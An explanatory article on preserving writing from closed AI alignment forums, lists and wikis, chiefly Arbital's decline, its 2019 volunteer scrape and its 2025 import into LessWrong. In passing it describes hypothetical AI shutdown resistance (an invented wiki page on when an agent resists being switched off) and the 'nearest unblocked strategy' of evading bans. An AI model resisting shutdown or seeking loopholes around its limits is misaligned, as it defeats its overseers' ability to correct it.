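# Migrating content from defunct alignment platforms, mailing lists and wikis

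## What were the early alignment sites and lists, and what does moving one involve?

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence that does what its makers intend. Much of the early writing on it appeared on mailing lists, group blogs, forums and wikis run by volunteers and small non-profits, rather than in journals and books. Several of these have since closed or become inactive. Moving their content means copying it to a site that is more likely to last, ideally while keeping old links and citations working.

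### The places in order of time

The first of these sites and lists belonged to transhumanists, who hope to extend human life and abilities through technology, and the last is a forum for professional researchers. Many people wrote on several of them, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

| Place | Opened | Closed | Content | Where it is now |
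|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians list | 1991 or 1992 | Early 2000s; the extropy-chat list took over | Transhumanism, with early discussion of AI risk | Messages from 1996 on in Wei Dai's archive; later ones in extropy-chat's own |
| SL4 ("Shock Level 4") | 6 February 2000 | No formal date; defunct by about 2011 | Superintelligence and its risks | Web archive, with a second copy on Wei Dai's site |
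| Overcoming Bias | November 2006 | Continued as Robin Hanson's blog | Essays on bias, rationality and the future | Hanson's blog; Yudkowsky's posts also on LessWrong |
| LessWrong | 26 February 2009 (beta) | Open | Essays and debate on rationality and AI | Its own site, on new software since 2017 |
| Old LessWrong wiki | 12 March 2009 | No single date; LessWrong's built-in wiki took over | Short entries on terms, indexes of posts | LessWrong, and a separate "old wiki" address |
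| Agent Foundations Forum | 18 March 2015 | 2018 | Technical notes on goals, decisions and self-modification | AI Alignment Forum |
| Arbital | 2015 | 2017 | Explanations of alignment and mathematics | LessWrong, since February 2025; also a mirror |
| AI Alignment Forum | 10 July 2018 (beta); 29 October 2018 (launch) | Open | Technical alignment research | Its own site |

The extropians list has the least certain start date. Max More (1996), president of the Extropy Institute, told a subscriber in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* that the list's first five years had no archive, which puts the start at about 1991. More (1999) wrote "1991 or 1992" in *Re: Nextropians*, and Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* gives 1991. The public archive began only in July 1996.

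Most of the dates between 2000 and 2009 come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*, which Issa Rice began. It lists a LessWrong beta in late February 2009, whereas an EA Forum history of the site gives "early March". Both are right, because Yudkowsky announced a beta with administrator-only posting on 26 February, and general posting opened on 5 March. The beta held no old posts yet. Yudkowsky's essays from Overcoming Bias, the group blog he had shared with the economist Robin Hanson, then became the new site's seed material, so LessWrong itself grew out of a migration.

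SL4 changed hosts early too. In a reply titled *Re: [SL4] washington post article*, Greg A (2000) quoted a message from 12 March 2000 whose header contains an address at ONElist, a commercial list service.

In the 2010s, MIRI opened its forum to the public as the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum after several months of private use. The 2015 date for Arbital marks the start of the project, not its first public page. Alexei Andreev recalled in *Arbital postmortem* (2018) that he contacted Yudkowsky that January and the two began work. The dates for the AI Alignment Forum come from its EA Forum entry, which describes the site as the successor to MIRI's forum.

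### Why the material still matters

Researchers still use arguments and terms that these sites and lists introduced or explained at greatest length, some of which have no other source. Arbital is the clearest case. According to the LessWrong team's announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), Yudkowsky alone wrote something like a quarter of a million words there, mostly on alignment. One page describes the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which a capable AI that is forbidden one harmful plan finds the closest plan that the ban does not cover. Another describes the "context disaster", in which a system behaves well during development and badly once it is more capable. Researchers now call much the same thing misgeneralisation, and a reader who knows only the newer word could easily miss the older argument. The team's reading list, *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles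 / The Arbital Sequence* (2025), lists "pivotal act", meaning an act that makes a large positive difference to the far future, among the ideas that people have misunderstood, and anyone who wants to settle what the term originally covered needs the original page.

The mailing lists matter more for their debates. Bill Hibbard, an early critic of the Singularity Institute's guidelines for safe AI, posted his objections to SL4. His web page, *SIAI critique*, has the critique and some of the replies, but refers readers to the SL4 archive for the "lively discussion" that followed, so losing the archive would mean losing much of an early dispute about AI safety. The Extropians list goes back further. *a double feature on the extropians*, written after reading through the old messages, describes being "constantly surprised" by how much of the modern debate on AI and existential risk was already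 there in 1996.

Some of this material is less at risk because it has been republished. MIRI turned the late 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, over how abruptly AI might overtake humanity, into an ebook, and Yudkowsky's main essay series also became books. Not every message is worth a researcher's time. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a moderated "topic focus" list that preferred advanced topics to rehashed basics, yet old subscribers still complained of repetition. But nobody can tell in advance which message a later historian or researcher will want, and text takes little space to store.

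### Scrapes, dumps, mirrors, imports and redirects

A scrape is a copy of a site made from outside by a program that downloads its pages one by one. It needs no help from the owner, so it is the usual method when the owner has lost interest. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of dated copies of web pages, consists largely of scrapes. A scrape captures what a visitor could have seen that day. It misses anything the server didn't show visitors, such as the full record of votes or the source text behind a page, and it tends to miss pages that no other page links to. Sites that assemble their pages in the reader's browser are even harder to scrape, since a simple scraper may save a page layout without its content.

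A data dump is a copy of the underlying database, and only the people who run the site can supply it. It can contain every revision, vote and comment as a separate record. The equivalent for a mailing list is an mbox file, which stores the messages with their senders, dates and threading data (the hidden identifiers that connect a reply to the message it answers). Some archives offer both web pages and the raw file. On the archive page for *distutils checkins*, a Python programmers' list, readers can browse each month by thread, subject, author or date, or download the entire raw archive, which was 145 kilobytes in early 2000. Anyone with the raw file can rebuild the web pages. Recovering the original messages from the web pages is harder because it means reversing the conversion from email and guessing at whatever was lost, a difficulty that came up with SL4.

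Dumps may include private material, such as email addresses and unpublished drafts, that somebody has to remove before publication. They are also nearly useless for ordinary reading. A dump of the Extropians messages is public, but Boyd Kane dismissed it as "just the raw data". He built a searchable copy of the messages and described it in *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026).

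A mirror is a site that serves a copy of another site's pages. It can be built from a scrape or a dump, and its quality depends on which was used. A message that Aleksei Riikonen (2009) sent to SL4, *Google, NASA and Kurzweil to found "Singularity University"*, is readable today on a mirror whose footer shows that the program hypermail generated the page in July 2013. Mirroring works very well for plain email. Arbital is harder to mirror because its pages did more than display text. Readers of the LessWrong announcement praised the existing Arbital mirror for loading quickly, but it doesn't let readers switch between "lenses" (alternative treatments of one subject, which Arbital showed as tabs) and has no working version of the claims on which readers could register a probability.

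An import goes further and writes the old content into the database of an active site, so the pages gain that site's search, comments and readership. On LessWrong, an imported encyclopedia page may become a wikitag, which is both an entry on a topic and, in most cases, a label that people attach to posts. The importers must convert the content, and when the new site lacks a feature of the old one, they must build it, imitate it, freeze it or drop it. LessWrong froze Arbital's guided reading paths and lists of prerequisites, which remain on the imported pages but can't be added to new ones.

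A redirect is a server rule that sends a reader from an old web address to the new one. It does not preserve content, but without it even a perfect import leaves every existing link broken. It works only while somebody pays for the old domain name and keeps a server running there, and it needs an accurate list that pairs each old page with its new location. Some site owners skip the list and send every old address to the new front page, so readers who follow an old link do not land on the article.

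### What a move can keep or lose

Five things are at stake in any of these operations: the text, its structure, its addresses, its context, and the ease of finding it. Take an invented page from an invented wiki, at an address that ends in "/p/4k7":

> **Guarded off-switch**
>
> Ada Moreau, 3 May 2016. Revision 12. 9 likes, 4 comments.
>
> Suppose that resisting shutdown costs an agent *c*. The agent resists when *c*<*U*(on)−*U*(off).
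>
> So a higher *c* only raises the price. See *Utility indifference*. Next in this guide: *Who sets the price?*
>
> How likely is a guarded switch to hold? (A slider; the readers' average is 20%.)

Every method except the redirect captures the text itself. If no copy exists when the server shuts down, the text can't be recovered.

Structure is everything that makes the sentences work as a page: the two links, the formula, the place in a guide, and the slider. Small conversion errors can break it. In HTML, "<" opens a formatting command, so a careless converter may read "<U" as the start of one and drop the rest of the formula. Moreau's page would then read "The agent resists when c", losing her argument but keeping nearly all her words. The static copy of Arbital's *By Editor*, an index of pages by author, has milder damage. The entry for one post should list the claims it discusses, but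 it shows three bare codes because the software that turned such codes into readable claims was not carried over.

Suppose a 2017 paper cites "/p/4k7". If an import gives the page a new address and nobody sets up a redirect, the text survives but the citation no longer leads to it. This gradual failure of links as pages move or disappear is called link rot, and it is common on the old lists. Kane found that most links in the Extropians messages no longer work, and put a button beside each one that looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine. Content drift, where the address still works but the content has changed, is harder to notice. Perhaps a later editor rewrote Moreau's second paragraph, or a stranger bought the lapsed domain. Even a faithful rebuild can cause content drift if a list archive numbers its pages in sequence, because one message missing near the start can shift all the later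 numbers, so that an old link opens the wrong message.

Context means the author, dates, comments, votes and revision history. If an import replaced the page's original date with the import date, 2025, Moreau would appear to have copied the people who copied her. If one of the four comments points out that a clever agent would first find a way to lower *c*, a copy without comments presents a refuted argument as an unanswered one. The 2017 paper cites the page as it stood at revision 8, not revision 12, so only the revision history can show what the paper was citing. Email carries much of its context in the message, so Greg A's reply of 2000 still has the sender's name, the time to the second and the whole post it answers. A wiki keeps the same information in separate database records, which a scrape of the visible pages can easily miss.

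Readers also need to be able to find the page. Moreau's text could be online, complete and correctly dated, and still have no readers, because nothing links to it and people now search for "shutdown resistance", a phrase she never used. Indexes help, but people moving a site tend to forget them. LessWrong Wiki's *2008 Articles* lists old posts in a table with each post's author and the concepts it introduced or discussed. Newcomers need that information, and copying only the posts would lose it. Wei Dai's Extropians archive has had an index for years, but Kane found it hard to navigate. Kane's version groups about 130,000 messages from the old list by topic and explains outdated abbreviations in a glossary. He could make it decades after the messages were written because somebody had kept the text, names and dates.

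## Why did Arbital close, and how did its pages last until 2025?

Arbital closed because it never found enough people to write for it and its founder burned out trying one remedy after another. The company shut down, but the website stayed online for seven more years, getting slower and losing functions, until LessWrong imported its public pages in February 2025. For much of that time, the easiest copy to read was one that volunteers had made in 2019 without the owners' help.

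### Two years and three plans

Yudkowsky proposed the project in the summer of 2014 to Alexei Andreev, a software developer. Andreev looked into earlier attempts to organise knowledge online, found that nearly all of them were dead, and said no. He changed his mind in January 2015. He recalled in *Arbital postmortem* that he had expected, at worst, to build a tool for Yudkowsky alone, which is roughly what happened for long stretches.

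Yudkowsky designed the site and Andreev wrote all the code. By that summer the plan had five parts, to be tackled more or less in order:

- explanations, in which each page taught one concept and the site arranged pages into a sequence to suit what the reader already knew
- debate, with comments of high quality gathered in one place
- notifications of new articles, comments and proposed edits
- ratings of pages and comments that would be hard to game
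- karma, a score for each user that would affect what the user could do

Yudkowsky described all this in a 55-page document. Andreev later guessed that the team had built perhaps 15% of it, and that a full specification of even that part would take about 200 pages. Anyone who took over Arbital would therefore have to maintain a large and unusual program whose design was mostly unwritten and known to only a few people.

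Arbital was meant to focus on AI safety, but the team feared that a site on that subject, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never be widely used, so they turned to mathematics. Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April 2016, and the three spent the next few months on intuitive explanations of topics such as logarithms and group theory. This is why Arbital's entry for itself in a surviving index describes the site as a place for "crowdsourced, intuitive math explanations", although people now mostly want its alignment pages.

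Many people wanted to read such explanations, but very few wanted to write them. At its height, Arbital had about a dozen regular writers, who produced a few pages each week, and 50 to 200 readers a day. Most of those readers arrived through a redirect from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem. In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, but this did not bring in writers. One person whom the team had approached for mathematics commented on the postmortem that almost nothing came of it because, on a site made of linked lessons, each explanation depended on others that its author had not checked. This dependence also makes a partial copy of Arbital less useful than a partial copy of a blog, since a lesson that assumes three others doesn't work well alone.

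The team also put much effort into "requisites", a system that recorded what each page taught and what a reader needed to know first. They had so little content to test it on that they ended up adjusting about 30 pages until the sequences came out right. Andreev later thought he should have looked for users instead. He regretted not trying to move MIRI's Agent Foundations Forum onto Arbital, which would at least have brought in some researchers, though the forum's posts would then have needed rescuing too.

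Late in 2016 the team gave up on mathematics and turned to discussion. They built the new design around claims, which were propositions that readers could vote on, and gave each claim its own page. They wanted bloggers to write on Arbital and attach claims to their posts. In December, *Arbital as single conversational locus* (alexei and Eric B, 2016) proposed the site as a new centre for the debates that had scattered as LessWrong declined. The team rebuilt the home page but kept most of the existing architecture, adding claims to software made for explanations.

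Early in 2017 Andreev burned out and took a month off. He came back convinced that people would not put serious work into better debates, just as they had not put it into explaining mathematics. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue as planned, and after a long discussion they left. Andreev spent the rest of the year on "Arbital 2.0", a separate blogging platform, and had it about 70% finished when he burned out again.

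Yudkowsky disagreed with part of this account. He replied to the postmortem that his design had included incentives for writers, but that the project ran out of time before anyone built them. He had never expected the versions that did exist to attract many users. The two explanations are compatible. Either way, work stopped halfway through a change of direction, leaving finished essays on alignment, half-finished mathematics courses and a barely adopted system of claims in one database.

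Andreev published *Arbital postmortem* on 30 January 2018, as he was closing the company and turning over all its software and intellectual property to MIRI. This was a good outcome for a failed start-up, because the rights went to an organisation that cared about the alignment pages and employed their main author, although the transfer did not include a programmer.

### Why the site decayed while it was still online

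The old site lost its active developers most of a year before the company closed, because Andreev's two colleagues had left and he was busy on a different program. In a 2017 status post, *What's up with Arbital?*, he told users that the existing version was "mostly stable, though a little slow sometimes". He thought it "pretty certain" that the platform would survive, since Yudkowsky was still writing there and relied heavily on its special features, and he expected MIRI to adopt it if the venture failed. He was right about both. In the comments, though, he called the technology somewhat obsolete, complained that the code had accumulated many unnecessary features, and gave new work on it low priority.

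Arbital's software was hard for anyone else to take over. It had a server program written in Go, a MySQL database and a browser interface built with Angular 1.0. These were common tools, but only Arbital used the code the team had built with them. One commenter on the postmortem compared it with MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, which would still be valuable if Wikipedia vanished. A small wiki that runs on MediaWiki gets repairs and upgrades from outside developers, and a new volunteer may already know how it works. Arbital had no outside developers, so anything that broke stayed broken until somebody who understood the code had time to look at it.

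Arbital's pages became slow to load early on. Andreev recalled that the team had to keep optimising the code so that pages would load "decently fast", and that work presumably stopped after 2017. He had already warned one would-be contributor that the index of mathematics pages would take a long time to load. Another reader recommended the alignment index in the comments on the postmortem and gave the same warning about it.

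Arbital's hosting also caused trouble. The site ran on Google App Engine, which runs customers' programs in an environment Google controls, so the owner must keep the program within Google's rules. In 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had briefly worked at Arbital, wrote that the site was going through "another round of slowly rotting away". Its search had broken, and App Engine's restrictions made it very hard to fix. Gwern, an essayist with a large personal wiki, quotes the remark in *Proposal*, which is about combining forums with wikis. "Another round" suggests that people had patched the site before, which would help explain how it lasted so long.

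According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, by the time of the import visitors could not register or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. Without logins, authors could no longer correct their own pages, and anyone who had used one of Arbital's private sub-sites could not retrieve its contents.

### The rescue of 2019

Patrick Stevens, who had written many of the mathematics pages, made the first known attempt to get Arbital's content out. In about 2018 he asked the owners for a data dump, and they told him it was "Too Difficult". He did not record why. Exporting a MySQL database is normally routine, so the obstacle was more likely the work of removing private material, which nobody was being paid to do. Stevens did not try to scrape the pages himself.

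In 2019 a LessWrong user called emmab, who found Arbital "unusably slow" and hard to search, saved its pages and posted a copy that anyone could download and read on their own computer. The copy was plain HTML except for the formulas, which relied on MathJax, a program that displays mathematics in the browser.

The first version had gaps. One reader could not find Yudkowsky's dialogue on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that assumes unlimited computing power, and got an error when trying its original address on Arbital. The scraper may have saved only the main version of each page and so missed the dialogue. The dialogue's address was that of the main page on Solomonoff induction with a short code added at the end, which is how Arbital seems to have linked to its lenses. The error on the live site could also explain the gap.

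The second version had the dialogue by 28 June 2019. emmab also restored other missing pages in this release, repaired the display of formulas, and fixed the links between pages. The links matter because a copy whose links all lead back to the slow original is little use for reading a course.

The second release also included the raw data in JSON and the program that turned it into web pages. Anyone who disliked the conversion could now improve it and run it again without requesting any pages from Arbital. emmab wanted people to work this way and had disabled the program's downloading code. To discourage people from scraping the struggling site again, emmab at first kept the program off GitHub and supplied it only inside the download. Some readers downvoted this decision. Another asked for a licence, and emmab released the program under the very permissive MIT and Unlicense licences. The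 program went onto GitHub later, after emmab learned what Arbital's own licence was.

Other people hosted the copy so that readers could browse it without downloading anything. A mirror at obormot.net served the first scrape and then switched to the second. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, also began serving Arbital's pages and had the missing dialogue by the end of June. Within weeks there were archives on two file-hosting services, a browsable copy on GitHub's web hosting and two mirrors. If the original server had failed for good that summer, the loss would have been fairly small.

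### What the copies kept

The text and the authors' names survived well. The obormot.net mirror has an index of pages ordered by likes, with a title, a one-line summary and an author for most entries. It covers Yudkowsky's essays on alignment, Stevens's group theory and a set of posts on AI control by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The copy is indiscriminate, so it also includes pages that an editor might well have thrown out. Arbital's index by editor lists test pages, notes from an "office hours" meeting with Yudkowsky in April 2016, and his list of the fixes he most wanted. These pages are now some of the best evidence of how the team worked.

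The connections between pages survived less well than the pages themselves. The GreaterWrong mirror can't switch between lenses, the alternative versions of a page, though the lenses are not necessarily lost. On the obormot.net mirror, the Solomonoff dialogue has its own entry, and so does a page on the arithmetical hierarchy for people who don't read formal logic. But a beginner who opens the main, technical page may never learn that an easier one exists. That is a real loss for the mathematics pages, which were meant to give different readers different explanations.

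The worst damage is to claims, many of which appear in the mirror's indexes only as codes. Their wording is probably elsewhere in the copy, because the index by likes gives other claims in full, but a reader would have to match codes to pages by hand. A less serious problem is that some pages contain unrendered markup. Arbital's own article about its turn to discussion shows "[toc:]" where the table of contents should be and "%%note:" where a note should open.

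No scrape could copy Arbital's private pages, which stayed in the database. A static copy also can't choose a reader's next lesson based on what they already know, because it has no accounts to store that information.

How much this matters depends on the page. One commenter on the first scrape guessed that Arbital's elaborate features had never added more than about 30% to the value of the writing. For the essays on alignment, even that seems high, since the argument about the nearest unblocked strategy works well as plain text. The features matter more for the guide to Bayes' rule, because Arbital was built to send readers through such material by different routes.

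A larger weakness of the mirrors was that old links still led to arbital.com, where pages might load normally, load slowly or return an error. The volunteers didn't control that domain and couldn't redirect it, so the mirrors mainly helped people who already knew about them. Even so, a commenter on the import announcement called the GreaterWrong copy "a really good resource for linking to", and anyone writing about alignment between 2019 and 2025 had good reason to link to it instead of the original.

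### Was Arbital's own code ever released?

Arbital's code was apparently never released publicly, though MIRI may have shared it privately, or a copy may exist somewhere obscure. In January 2018 Andreev thought a release was likely, because several people, including an investor, had asked for one. One commenter wanted a private installation for writing about charities, and offered to contribute documentation and set-up scripts so that others could run their own.

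The scraper by emmab turns saved Arbital data into static pages, and the software behind GreaterWrong provides a different way to read them. Both programs have their source on GitHub and are easy to mistake for Arbital's own software, but neither can run Arbital.

Without a public release of Arbital's code and data, volunteers could save the pages but not the software that had made them interactive. A release would have let a volunteer set up a second Arbital on a faster server, with working lenses and claims. The LessWrong team had MIRI's cooperation but still chose not to keep the old software running. They rebuilt lenses inside their own site and revived an old prediction feature to replace claims.

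## What did the 2025 import of Arbital into LessWrong keep and lose?

The import kept Arbital's public pages, with their authors, revision histories and many of the connections between them. It left out private pages and froze the features that guided readers from one lesson to the next. The main uncertainty is whether old links work. The LessWrong team promised to redirect arbital.com addresses to the matching LessWrong pages, but apparently never announced that it had done so.

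Four people from the team, whom GreaterWrong lists as RobertM, jimrandomh, Ben Pace and Ruby, posted the announcement just after midnight UTC on 20 February 2025. They had worked with MIRI, which had owned Arbital's intellectual property since 2018. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* does not mention asking the volunteers who wrote the mathematics pages separately. It limits the import to "public" content, which excludes Arbital's private sub-sites, and gives no total for the number of pages or words. The imported pages include Yudkowsky's quarter of a million words, enough for about three ordinary books, and work by Paul Christiano, Nate Soares (another alignment researcher) and many others.

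The team almost certainly worked from Arbital's database rather than a scrape. The best evidence is the edit history of *Orthogonality Thesis*, the page on the claim that an AI of any level of intelligence could pursue almost any goal. The AI Alignment Forum, which displays the same wiki pages as LessWrong, lists 33 revisions of this page, with each editor's name, the date and the number of characters added and removed. A program that downloaded only the visible pages would have missed nearly all of this. With MIRI's cooperation, the team apparently got the data dump that Patrick Stevens had requested unsuccessfully.

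### What happened to each feature

LessWrong's existing wiki pages were mostly labels for posts, while Arbital's were mostly articles, so the team redesigned LessWrong's pages. It released the new design a few weeks early to find bugs and "to see how many people complained". It also let users create pages that are not labels. Until then, the only such pages were ones the site had imported itself.

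| Feature | What it did for a reader | Result | On LessWrong now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenses | Offered other treatments of the same subject, as tabs | Rebuilt | Users can add lenses and link to one directly |
| Summaries | Gave a preview when the reader pointed at a link | Rebuilt | A page can have several, under titled tabs |
| Red links | Marked a concept that nobody had explained yet | Rebuilt | A link to a missing wiki page turns red |
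| Likes | Showed which pages other readers valued | Changed | Likes also decide the order of pages in the main index |
| Claims | Let readers give a probability for a proposition | Rebuilt | The team revived LessWrong's own prediction boxes |
| Comments | Collected objections and replies | Changed | Comments have a separate discussion view |
| Edit history | Showed who had changed the text, and when | Changed | It also covers lenses, summaries and page settings |
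| Guides and paths | Led the reader through pages in a teaching order | Imported read-only | Old paths remain; users can't make new ones |
| Prerequisites | Listed what the reader should know first | Imported read-only | Old lists remain on imported pages |
| Page speeds | Marked an explanation as quick or slow | Imported read-only | Old markings remain on imported pages |
| Private domains | Gave a group a closed area for its own pages | Absent | The import covered public content only |

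Claims were easy to rebuild because LessWrong posts could once contain interactive predictions, which were almost the same thing. These ran on a service from Ought, a non-profit AI research lab. When Ought shut the service down, the LessWrong team copied the existing questions and answers into its own database and made them read-only. The Arbital import gave the team a reason to make predictions interactive again.

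Likes look the same as before but measure something different. A like on LessWrong carries the weight of the user's strong vote, which is greater for users with a long record on the site, so a score of 11 may come from two or three people. Likes don't affect the author's karma. As on Arbital, anyone can see who liked a page. In reply to a comment, one of the team said that he and Ben Pace had supplied much of the early total by going through the pages themselves. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what Arbital's readers liked, and the old mirror's list of pages by likes is still the better record.

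The import froze the features that made Arbital a teaching site. Andreev defined an Arbital path as a "linear sequence of pages" tailored to teach one concept to a particular user. LessWrong displays the old paths, but nobody can add new pages to them. Prerequisites are frozen too. The orthogonality page still has the line "Requires: Paperclip maximizer", which sends a beginner to the page about an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, but nobody can add a newer, better introduction to that line. The paths and prerequisite lists will slowly go out of date as the articles around them change.

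Freezing the lists was still a reasonable choice. Andreev's team had barely tested its system of requisites, and a working version would have needed new tools for both authors and readers. Dropping them would have saved some more work, but the imported courses would have become separate articles.

Nothing similar partly made up for the loss of the private domains, whose contents are presumably still in the database that MIRI received. Publishing them would have been worse than losing them, because people wrote them expecting them to stay private.

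### The faults that readers found

Most of the reported faults were small. For example, the team's reading list, *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, had a broken link to the page on pivotal acts, which the team fixed after a reader pointed it out.

The same list had a worse problem for people who received it by email: every link failed. The links were relative, meaning that they gave only the part of each address after the site's name. They had worked in the wiki page from which the team copied the list, because a browser with LessWrong open can fill in the missing name. An email program can't, so it treated the first part of the path, "w", as the name of a website.

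A reader of the article on category theory noticed what looked like typos. The reader guessed that the author had written "terminal objects" as a link and that the import had replaced the link's text with the linked page's title, "terminal object". If so, the same fault could affect any sentence in which an author had adapted a page's title to fit the grammar. A missing plural does little harm in most places, but it makes a mathematical text look careless, and a program that checks for broken links won't find it.

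Another fault was that users trying to attach an imported concept to a post couldn't find it in the search box unless someone had edited its page since the import. One user found that an invisible edit, such as adding a space at the end of a paragraph, made the page appear. The likely cause is that LessWrong updated its search index when a user saved a page, and the import bypassed that step.

The complaint about comments was more about design than conversion. A reader wanted to dispute part of "Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals", an Arbital page that replies to an objection. The comment button hid the article and opened a box for discussing "the wikitag on this page" and proposing changes. That wording suits an encyclopedia entry, where the usual question is accuracy, but not an essay with a thesis. One of the team agreed that the wording was wrong, but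 thought comments should stay less prominent on wiki pages than on posts because more of the comments would be out of date.

The import did at least keep the old comments. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, Geraschenko (2016) objected that people defend a true but useless form of the orthogonality thesis, then rely on a useful but implausible one. LessWrong's discussion of the thesis now includes this comment, Yudkowsky's replies, and remarks from the talk page of the old LessWrong wiki. On that talk page, a user proposed in May 2016 that the wiki send readers to Arbital's page instead of repairing its own, which the import more or less did nine years later. But the combined discussion covers several versions of the article, and readers have to work out which one each comment is about.

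One fault that looks like a result of the 2025 import predates it. Somebody had already copied the text of the orthogonality page to LessWrong, and by April 2024 the AI Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis* showed the word "null" where Yudkowsky had used a symbol for an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The formula's typesetting code had been lost in the copying, though one reader thought "null" was a broken link. The formula has since been repaired by hand.

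### One article on three sites

Arbital's article on Solomonoff induction shows how each kind of copy affected the same material. On Arbital, the article had a short main page and a long dialogue attached to it as a lens. The main page defines the method in two dense paragraphs. Solomonoff induction predicts the next item in a sequence by considering every computable way of making the prediction, giving simpler ones more weight, and adjusting the weights as data come in.

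The dialogue covers the same material for readers who don't yet see the point. Ashley, a computer scientist, has never heard of the theory, and Blaine thinks it is wonderful. Ashley keeps making Blaine go back and start earlier. They reach the definition by first discussing chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, and in 1950 Claude Shannon described a method for playing it perfectly with unlimited computing power. Blaine concludes that Shannon, unlike Poe, understood the problem, even though a practical program was still decades away. A reader baffled by the main page might well follow the dialogue.

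The static copy on obormot.net is the plainest of the three and has the clearest labels. Above the text of *Solomonoff induction* (Yudkowsky, 2015), it shows the original arbital.com address, the author's name, a one-line summary and the dates of the first and last versions (5 August and 30 December 2015). In the two comments directly below, M Yass asks whether there is any evidence that simplicity, in the sense of using little memory, is the right basis for prediction, and Gurkenglas answers that the theory measures a program's length, not its memory use. Beginners could easily make the same mistake, so the comments are useful there.

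The GreaterWrong mirror has Arbital's full *Solomonoff induction* dialogue on a separate page titled "Intro Dialogue (Math 2)". "Math 2" is Arbital's label for the level of mathematics a reader needs. The mirror has no tabs to connect this page to the main one.

LessWrong restored the tabs. In October 2025, Yudkowsky's page there had three tabs, labelled "Main", "Intro Dialogue (Math 2)" and "LW Wiki". The last appears to be LessWrong's existing entry on the subject. Both sites had an article with the same title, and the team could keep both by making one a lens on the other. Without lenses, the team would have had to delete one article, merge the two or retitle one.

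The page also has connections that neither mirror could provide. It names two parent pages, one on inductive priors and one on why researchers study methods that need unlimited computing power. A list of 76 LessWrong posts on the subject follows the article, and Arbital's readers would never have come across most of them. However, the comments are hidden behind a counter, and the one-line summary isn't on the page, though it may appear in previews.

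The dates are less reliable. LessWrong's header for *Solomonoff induction* gives the last update as 17 December 2015, 13 days earlier than the date on the static copy. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, lists the last edit as RobertM's on 19 February 2025, about two hours before the announcement. That edit was presumably part of the import. Anyone citing the page from GreaterWrong could easily date the 2015 text to 2025 and credit it to RobertM. Other pages kept their original details. The 2016 proposal to make Arbital the centre of online debate, for example, still lists alexei and Eric B as its editors and has its original December date.

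The main Solomonoff page contains no formulas, so the orthogonality page is a better test of how well the mathematics survived. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* uses a less-than sign with a small V beside it to compare outcomes, and similar symbols for the preferences of the paperclip-making AI. The imported page displays these properly. Where a formula touches a hyphen or a quotation mark, the mirror tends to print the underlying code, so "high-U outcome" has dollar signs around the U. The mirror's conversion also lost some of the underscores that mark subscripts, which makes one sentence comparing two orderings close to unreadable.

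The LessWrong team took similar care with Arbital's private markup. For example, LessWrong's version of the article on Arbital's turn to discussion has a numbered footnote where the static copy of the Arbital page still has the raw code for a note. This work is tedious and has to be done separately for each code the old software used, but it largely determines whether people will read a page or only consult it.

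### Why some pages are harder to edit

The team invited readers to improve stubs, fill in red links and finish incomplete pages. It set a "substantially higher bar" for changes to good Arbital pages, especially those in a "single author" voice. It didn't list criteria for meeting that bar, so the decision depends on the judgement of whoever reviews the change.

A stricter rule makes sense for these pages because people read them partly to learn what Yudkowsky thinks. Many of Arbital's alignment pages argue for a position, and some introduce the terms they explain. If a stranger improves a sentence in one of them, readers may quote it as Yudkowsky's. An ordinary encyclopedia entry doesn't carry this risk because readers don't take it as one person's view.

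An older version of the orthogonality page said, in its strong form of the thesis, that there is no extra difficulty in "creating" an intelligent agent to pursue a goal. The present version refers to the "existence" of such an agent. Readers could take the old wording as a claim about how hard it is for engineers to build a machine with the goals they choose, which many people in the field think is very hard. The new wording is a claim about which machines are possible. The page history attributes the change to Yudkowsky, apparently in November 2023, so it is the author's clarification of his own view. If another reader had made the same edit, it would have looked like a correction or distortion of that view.

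That date also shows that Yudkowsky could still edit Arbital six years after the project stopped, even if other users had trouble logging in. The GreaterWrong mirror also has the new wording, so its copy of this page must be more recent than the 2019 scrapes.

The page's header credits "Eliezer Yudkowsky, et al." and gives 20 February 2025, the day of the announcement, as the last update. In that update, a user called Morpheus changed about twenty characters. Of the page's 33 revisions, 28 date from 2017 or earlier. The edit history is therefore more useful than the header date for checking whether Yudkowsky held a view before some later development in AI.

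### Were lenses worth rebuilding?

Some of Arbital's old readers thought that its special features had added little to the writing, and the history of the Solomonoff dialogue partly supports them. The dialogue did better where people were already looking than behind a tab on a site that few visited. People repeatedly shared it outside Arbital by simpler means. A LessWrong user posted a link to it in 2017, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo posted an excerpt in January 2021. Two months later the whole text appeared as an ordinary post, *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021), which drew 32 comments. The discussion page for the imported article had three comments in October 2025.

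The LessWrong team's case for lenses has more to do with authors than readers. One team member argued in the comments that the central problem of any wiki is deciding which edits to accept. An expert who reads a Wikipedia article often thinks, "I could write a much better page," but does nothing, because rewriting it takes a lot of work and the previous author is likely to want the old version back. With lenses, the expert writes a new tab and leaves the old text alone. If readers prefer the new version, it can move up and eventually take the old one's place. The result should also sound less like it was written by a committee.

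This fits well with the stricter rule on editing. A reader who thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about orthogonality has little chance of changing his page, and arguably shouldn't be able to. But they can write a lens explaining their disagreement, which other readers can open with one click.

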